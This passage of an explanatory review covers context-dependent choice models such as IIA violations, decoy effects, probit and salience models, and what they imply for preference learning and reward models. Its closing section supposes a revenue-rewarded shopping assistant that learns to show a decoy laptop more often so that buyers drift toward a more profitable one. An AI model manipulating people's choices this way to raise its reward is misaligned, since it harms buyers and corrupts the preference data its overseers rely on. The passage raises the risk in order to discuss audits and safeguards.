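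The model needs choices from sets of different sizes. Seshadri and colleagues prove that data from every choice set of two sizes are enough, provided at least one of the sizes is larger than two and smaller than the full collection. For ten answers, all the pairs and triples would be enough, a total of 165 choice sets. A model that let every option have a different value in every set would need data from all 1,013 possible choice sets.

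The number of parameters also grows quickly, from 89 for ten options to almost a million for a thousand. Seshadri and colleagues therefore propose a smaller version that gives each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them. Multiplying one option's first list by another's second list gives the context term for that pair. With two numbers in each list, a thousand options need only 4,000 parameters.

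They tested both versions on 5,029 commuting trips and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco. The data clearly violated IIA. The smaller version predicted new choices better than Luce's model, a mixture of several Luce models, and the full version. The mixture represents groups of people with different fixed tastes, so its weaker predictions are some evidence that a mix of tastes doesn't explain the violations. But the travelers weren't randomly assigned to choice sets. People who have no car may also differ in how much they like buses, and the context terms could reflect that difference.

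### Weights that move with the choice set

A term for each pair of options is no help with an answer nobody has seen before, and AI systems rarely write exactly the same long answer twice. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, attach the context effects to attributes instead:

weight of attribute p = base weight + sum over attributes q of A(p, q) × (average of q in the choice set)

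In their example, a diner normally gives speed of service and wine selection a weight of 1 each, and price a weight of −1. Each extra point of average price in the choice set lowers the weight of speed by 1 and raises that of wine by 1. Steak Deluxe scores 1 for price, 0 for speed and 1 for wine, while Château Caviar scores 1, −3 and 2. With the normal weights, Steak Deluxe is better, with a total of 0 against −2. But the average price of the two restaurants is 1, so the weight of speed falls to 0 and that of wine rises to 2. Château Caviar is then better, with a total of 3 against 1.

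Adding a third restaurant to this example, Burger Express, with scores of −1, 2 and −1, lowers the average price to a third of a point and restores most of the weight the model gives to speed.

| Restaurant | Share with fixed weights | Share with moving weights | Share when Burger Express is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak Deluxe | 88% | 12% | 29% |
| Château Caviar | 12% | 88% | 15% |
| Burger Express | not offered | not offered | 56% |

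The steakhouse's share rises from 12% to 29%, so the model can violate regularity. Burger Express isn't a decoy in the usual sense, because it gets more than half of the choices.

A developer needs attribute scores for every option, but the number of parameters depends only on the number of attributes (12 for three attributes, 420 for twenty). The model can therefore make predictions about new options, but it uses only each set's average attribute scores, so it gives the same weights to any two sets with the same averages. Bushong and colleagues kept the averages constant and found that a wider range changed people's choices, which this model can't reproduce.

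When Tomlinson and Benson fitted their models to existing data, they found that people chose more expensive hotels from sets with high star ratings and were more averse to oily sushi when more of the sushi on offer was oily. They describe these findings as correlations. Someone looking for a luxurious weekend will probably search for highly rated hotels and pay more, even if the ratings of the other hotels don't influence their choice.

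Neural networks can learn more complicated relationships. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes two designs. The first scores each option against every other option and combines the results. In the paper's example, a scores 1.1 and b scores 0.8 when the third option is c, but a scores 0.7 and b scores 0.9 when it is d. The second averages the whole choice set into a summary, then scores each option using that summary. Both can score options that weren't in the training data, but the pairwise design can't represent an effect that occurs only when two particular options appear together. The summary design can capture some of these effects but is harder to interpret.

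### One ranking behind changing attention

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) assumes, unlike the models so far, that there is one true ranking. Each attribute has a fixed weight, but people who compare two items use only the attributes on which those items differ most. The true ranking is the one people would produce by weighing every attribute, as Bower and Balzano think they would if they could rank all the items at once.

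Bower and Balzano's example comes from a study by Kaufman and colleagues (2017), who showed people pairs of US legislative districts and asked which was more compact. Everyone chose district A over B, and 67% chose B over C, but only 70% chose A over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B. Bower and Balzano suggest that when people compare A with either of the others, they mostly notice how far the outline bends inward. B and C look alike in this respect, so people have to compare their other features.

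The analyst has to know in advance how people select attributes, because a wrong guess can reverse the predicted preferences. In the earlier example of circular preferences, three options score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on equally important attributes. Under pairwise normalization, the first beats the second. If people look only at the largest difference, the second beats the first, because it is 2 points ahead on the third attribute and only 1 behind on each of the others. The other two comparisons also reverse, so an analyst who assumed the wrong rule would correctly predict that preferences are circular but get all three comparisons wrong.

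Every attribute also has to stand out in some of the comparisons. If screen quality doesn't stand out in any pair of laptops, no number of comparisons will reveal its weight.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask people about salience directly instead of guessing the rule. They study robots that work near people. Someone may always value safety over speed, but the robot's distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. The person sees two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a single attribute, such as distance from the stove, or says that the two are equal, for instance because the stove is off in both. The learner infers from these answers how the situation changes each attribute. The person then answers ordinary questions about which situation they prefer, and the learner uses those answers to infer how they trade one attribute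 against another.

In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternative methods to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes an earlier stage in which every method used 100 questions when one attribute depended on the situation, or 300 when three did.

Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person and how far to stay from a stove. They answered 100 questions about each distance and rated versions trained on 25, 50 or all 100 of their answers, without knowing which was which. All three versions did better than one that ignored the situation, and 50 answers did better than 25, but the ratings leveled off after that. Half of the participants wanted roughly the same behavior around people and the other six described five different variations, so a robot trained on the most common pattern would have been wrong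 for many of them. Only the participants judged whether the robot had learned their preferences, and with twelve people the study could easily have missed a small gain from the last 50 answers.

The method requires attributes that a person can name and judge separately, such as distance from the stove. It is less clear how to break down the quality of an essay this way. The context in the kitchen example is the situation, such as a hot stove, which is a good reason to care more about distance. The method offers no direct way to correct for decoys, where the context is the other options, because adding a third laptop to a choice is usually no reason to care more about battery life.

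### Values that rise and fall together

In the bus example, IIA fails only because people who like one bus tend to like the other, and a model can represent this by letting the values of the two buses vary together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the probit model, in which the options' values follow a joint normal distribution with an average for each option and a correlation for each pair.

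They prove that comparisons between two options can't reveal these correlations. To see why, suppose that for the commuters, the car and the two buses have the same average value and vary equally, and the car's value is unrelated to the buses' values.

| Correlation between the two buses | Car against either bus | Red bus against blue bus | Car's share when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|
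| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| Almost 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Choices between any two options split evenly whatever the correlation, so an analyst who sees only pairs can't tell the rows apart. Choices of the best of three do distinguish them, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such choices determine all the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. The amount of data has to grow roughly with the square of the number of options, because every pair must appear in enough of the triples.

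Choices between pairs of options can reveal correlations if the analyst knows which choices came from the same person. Someone who prefers each of two buses to the car provides evidence that people who like one bus tend to like the other, even if that person never saw all three options at once. In one of the simulations, the options were equally good on average, and each method had to predict a person's choice between two options from how that person ranked four others. Luce's model and a probit model trained on pairs got about 50% right, no better than guessing. A probit model trained on choices among three options got 79%, and a method that tracked each user's ratings got 78%.

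The gain was much smaller on real ratings of jokes, films and sushi. In the sushi data where everyone had ranked every item, accuracy rose from 66% with Luce's model to 68%, and elsewhere the two models' accuracies were usually within about a percentage point of each other. Such models could also be used to decide what to offer. For a two-item sushi menu, Luce's model recommended two kinds of tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. The model trained on choices from sets of three replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people then found their favorite on the menu.

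*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues. If annotators belong to hidden groups with different preferences, pairwise comparisons can't identify those groups, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary. But larger choice sets aren't enough by themselves to capture context effects. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains language models on choices from larger sets, but one version of its method uses the multinomial logit model, which assumes IIA.

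The probit model can violate IIA, but like every random utility model, it can't violate regularity. It can't explain why adding z raised y's share from 40% to 55% in the invented data. With 100 choices from each set, the best fit any random utility model can achieve is a 47.5% share for y in both sets. That fit implies that everyone who picks z would otherwise have picked x, which is odd if z is a worse version of y. A developer who finds that an added option raises another option's share needs a different kind of model.

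### What a score means when the model is wrong

Most developers will continue to fit one score per option to pairwise comparisons, so it matters what those scores represent when they can't match the real preferences exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real preferences on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

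Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 two thirds of the time, 2 beats 3 two thirds of the time, and 3 beats 1 two thirds of the time. If the developer compares each pair equally often, all three answers get the same score. But if the developer collects 1,000 comparisons of each of the first two pairs and 100 of the third, answer 1 gets the highest score. The fitted model then predicts that answer 1 will beat answer 3 about 74% of the time, though it actually wins only a third of the time. If a different pair had the fewest comparisons, a different answer would get the highest score. So the ranking can depend on how often the developer compares each pair, even when every choice set is a pair and the preferences never change.

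More data don't solve the problem when no single score can fit the preferences. In a simulation of this case, Pukdee and colleagues found that the scores settled on the closest fit as the data grew, but after 131,072 comparisons the predicted probabilities were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences did fit the model. Rawat describes the result of pooling different people's comparisons as a summary produced by the sampling, the model and the training objective, not a neutral human preference.

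Giving the reward model more detail about each answer has a similar limit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same circle of three answers. If a reward model can't distinguish answers 1 and 3, it has to give them the same score, so it predicts an even split where the true figure is one in three. Distinguishing them removes that error, but no scores can fit the whole circle. On real preference data, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A reward model could in principle ignore the extra detail and do no worse, so the increase beyond that point probably came from limited data or imperfect training.

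### Wrong about the person or wrong about the options

A learner can also go wrong by assuming too simple a model of the person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how far such errors carry over into the reward learned from watching what people do. They first show that in tasks with continuous actions, for any data set, a person's behavior could differ only slightly from the assumed model and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. But the proof relies on a person who departs from the assumed model only at the exact actions in the data.

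Under a further condition, roughly that making something more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average gap between real and assumed behavior. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. In their experiments with simulated and real human behavior, though, small errors in the human model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

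Even a limited error can reverse a close ranking. If the pair in the invented data reflects what people really think, a learner that is trained only on the larger set and ignores the effect of z will wrongly rank y above x.

A robot learning someone's preferences can also misjudge which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. It can make this mistake even if it correctly models how the shopper chooses between the peanuts they have noticed.

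Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by whether the best option was available to the person and how the real choice set overlaps with the assumed one. Some do no harm on average. If the person would choose the same thing from either set, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse, the gains and losses cancel out.

The worst mistakes occurred when the person lacked the best option and had others that the robot didn't know about. In one simulation, a person with only two bad routes took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, and concluded that the person wanted a long route through lava. The average loss from these mistakes was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot knew all the person's options but wrongly assumed there were better ones too. The median loss was zero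 in both cases, so a few large losses account for much of the 2.06 average.

The two kinds of mistake need different remedies. A better theory of decoys won't help a developer whose records omit the options shown. Comparison data sets for reward models usually include both answers, but logs of clicks and purchases often omit the rejected options, which is why Devine and colleagues had to reconstruct the choice sets in their wine study. Accurate records matter even more for the context-dependent models, which also use the other options to adjust the scores.

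### Better predictions and the choice of context

Adding context terms makes it easier to fit noise. One of Seshadri and colleagues' data sets had 3,355 choices in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the odd one out. The full version of their model has 14,279 parameters for the 120 photographs, over four times the number of choices. It predicted new data better than Luce's model but much worse than the versions with fewer parameters. In simulations with six options, they also tested IIA by comparing Luce's model with one that had separate values for every choice set. With small and medium amounts of data, this test often rejected IIA when it was true. A test based on their own model wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should.

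A developer may also have a model that predicts every choice correctly and still not know what to do. Suppose an AI system has to give a user one answer, with no alternatives beside it. The context-dependent model predicts that people will favor x in the pair and y in the larger set, but the user is in neither situation. Seshadri and colleagues begin with a version of their model that includes a base value for each answer, separate from any context effects, then absorb these values into the context terms without changing any prediction. So in this model, choices from sets of two or more can't reveal what an answer is worth by itself.

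The developer has to decide how much each context should count. If the score is a weighted average of the log odds in the two sets, x ranks above y when the pair has more than 44% of the weight. If the developer fits a single score without modeling context, the mix of choice sets in the data determines the weights. Modeling the context separately at least lets the developer choose the weights deliberately and explain them. The weights could reflect how often each situation arises, which context people trust more on reflection, or another of the targets discussed earlier.

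### Changing what annotators do

Different data would help with some of these problems more than better models would. The table lists changes a developer could make to a set of ordinary pairwise comparisons.

| Change | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add a third answer to some pairs at random | Whether the third answer changes the odds of the other two or raises the share of either | Whether shifting values or a mix of tastes changed the odds, unless a share rose |
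| Repeat the same set with the same person | How often answers change for no visible reason | Whether people remembered their first answer |
| Record who made each comparison | Which answers appeal to the same people | How anyone would choose from a larger set if context changes their values |
| Also collect separate scores | Whether comparing answers changes what people pay attention to | Which way of judging is better |
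| Ask about one attribute at a time | How the situation changes that attribute's importance | How people trade it against other attributes |

Experiments that add third answers at random need a lot of data. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in an answer's share from 60% to 50%, a researcher needs about 400 choices made with the third answer present and 400 made without it. Collecting that many for every pair of answers is impractical, but a developer could add the same kind of third answer (such as a copy of one answer with a mistake in it) to the choices for many different prompts and estimate the average effect.

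Randomly assembled choice sets may be enough to detect context effects. In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) asked people which of several foods was most similar to another food. They designed some of the sets to produce context effects and assembled others at random. IIA failed in both kinds of set, and nearly as badly in the random ones. The researchers found no sign that participants fell into groups with different views of similarity, so a mix of opinions is an unlikely explanation for the violations. Whether the same is true of preferences between AI outputs is unknown, because judging how alike two foods are is a different task from deciding which answer is better.

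### When the learner also chooses the options

Recommender systems and shopping assistants often learn from choices among options they selected themselves. Selecting the options can speed up learning, for example by showing people pairs whose ranking is uncertain. But the options in these pairs are often close in value, which is when decoys have the most influence. Concentrating on a narrow range of comparisons can also reduce accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues varied how training pairs were selected in a simulation. They found that favoring either very strong or very weak answers as the rejected ones left the comparisons poorly connected, which reliably predicted poor accuracy.

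The risk is greater when the system is rewarded for what people choose. Suppose x, y and z are laptops, buyers respond to them as the annotators did, and a shop earns more from y. At first, the assistant shows z in half of its sessions, and a model that fits one score per laptop to the results puts x slightly ahead. If the assistant is trained to increase revenue, it will learn to show z more often, because z raises y's share. Once z appears in 90% of sessions, the same method predicts that 56% of buyers will prefer y to x. Buyers still respond to each choice set as before, but the shop now has data that seem to justify recommending y.

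An assistant that experiments with different displays and keeps those that earn more could discover the decoy by trial and error, without anyone intending it. A model with context terms would speed up the discovery, since it estimates how much each option helps or hurts every other. An auditor could use the same estimates to check whether a shop keeps displaying a laptop that almost nobody buys but that raises sales of a more profitable one.

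As a precaution, the developer can choose the options at random in a fraction of sessions and learn preferences only from those. The assistant could still adapt its displays in the other sessions, but this wouldn't change the evidence it learns from. Random selection doesn't remove the effect of z, and the developer still has to decide how often z should appear in the random sessions. It also doesn't protect buyers in the other sessions, where the assistant would still be rewarded for showing z. Preventing that requires rewarding the assistant for something else, such as whether buyers are still satisfied with their laptops a few months later.
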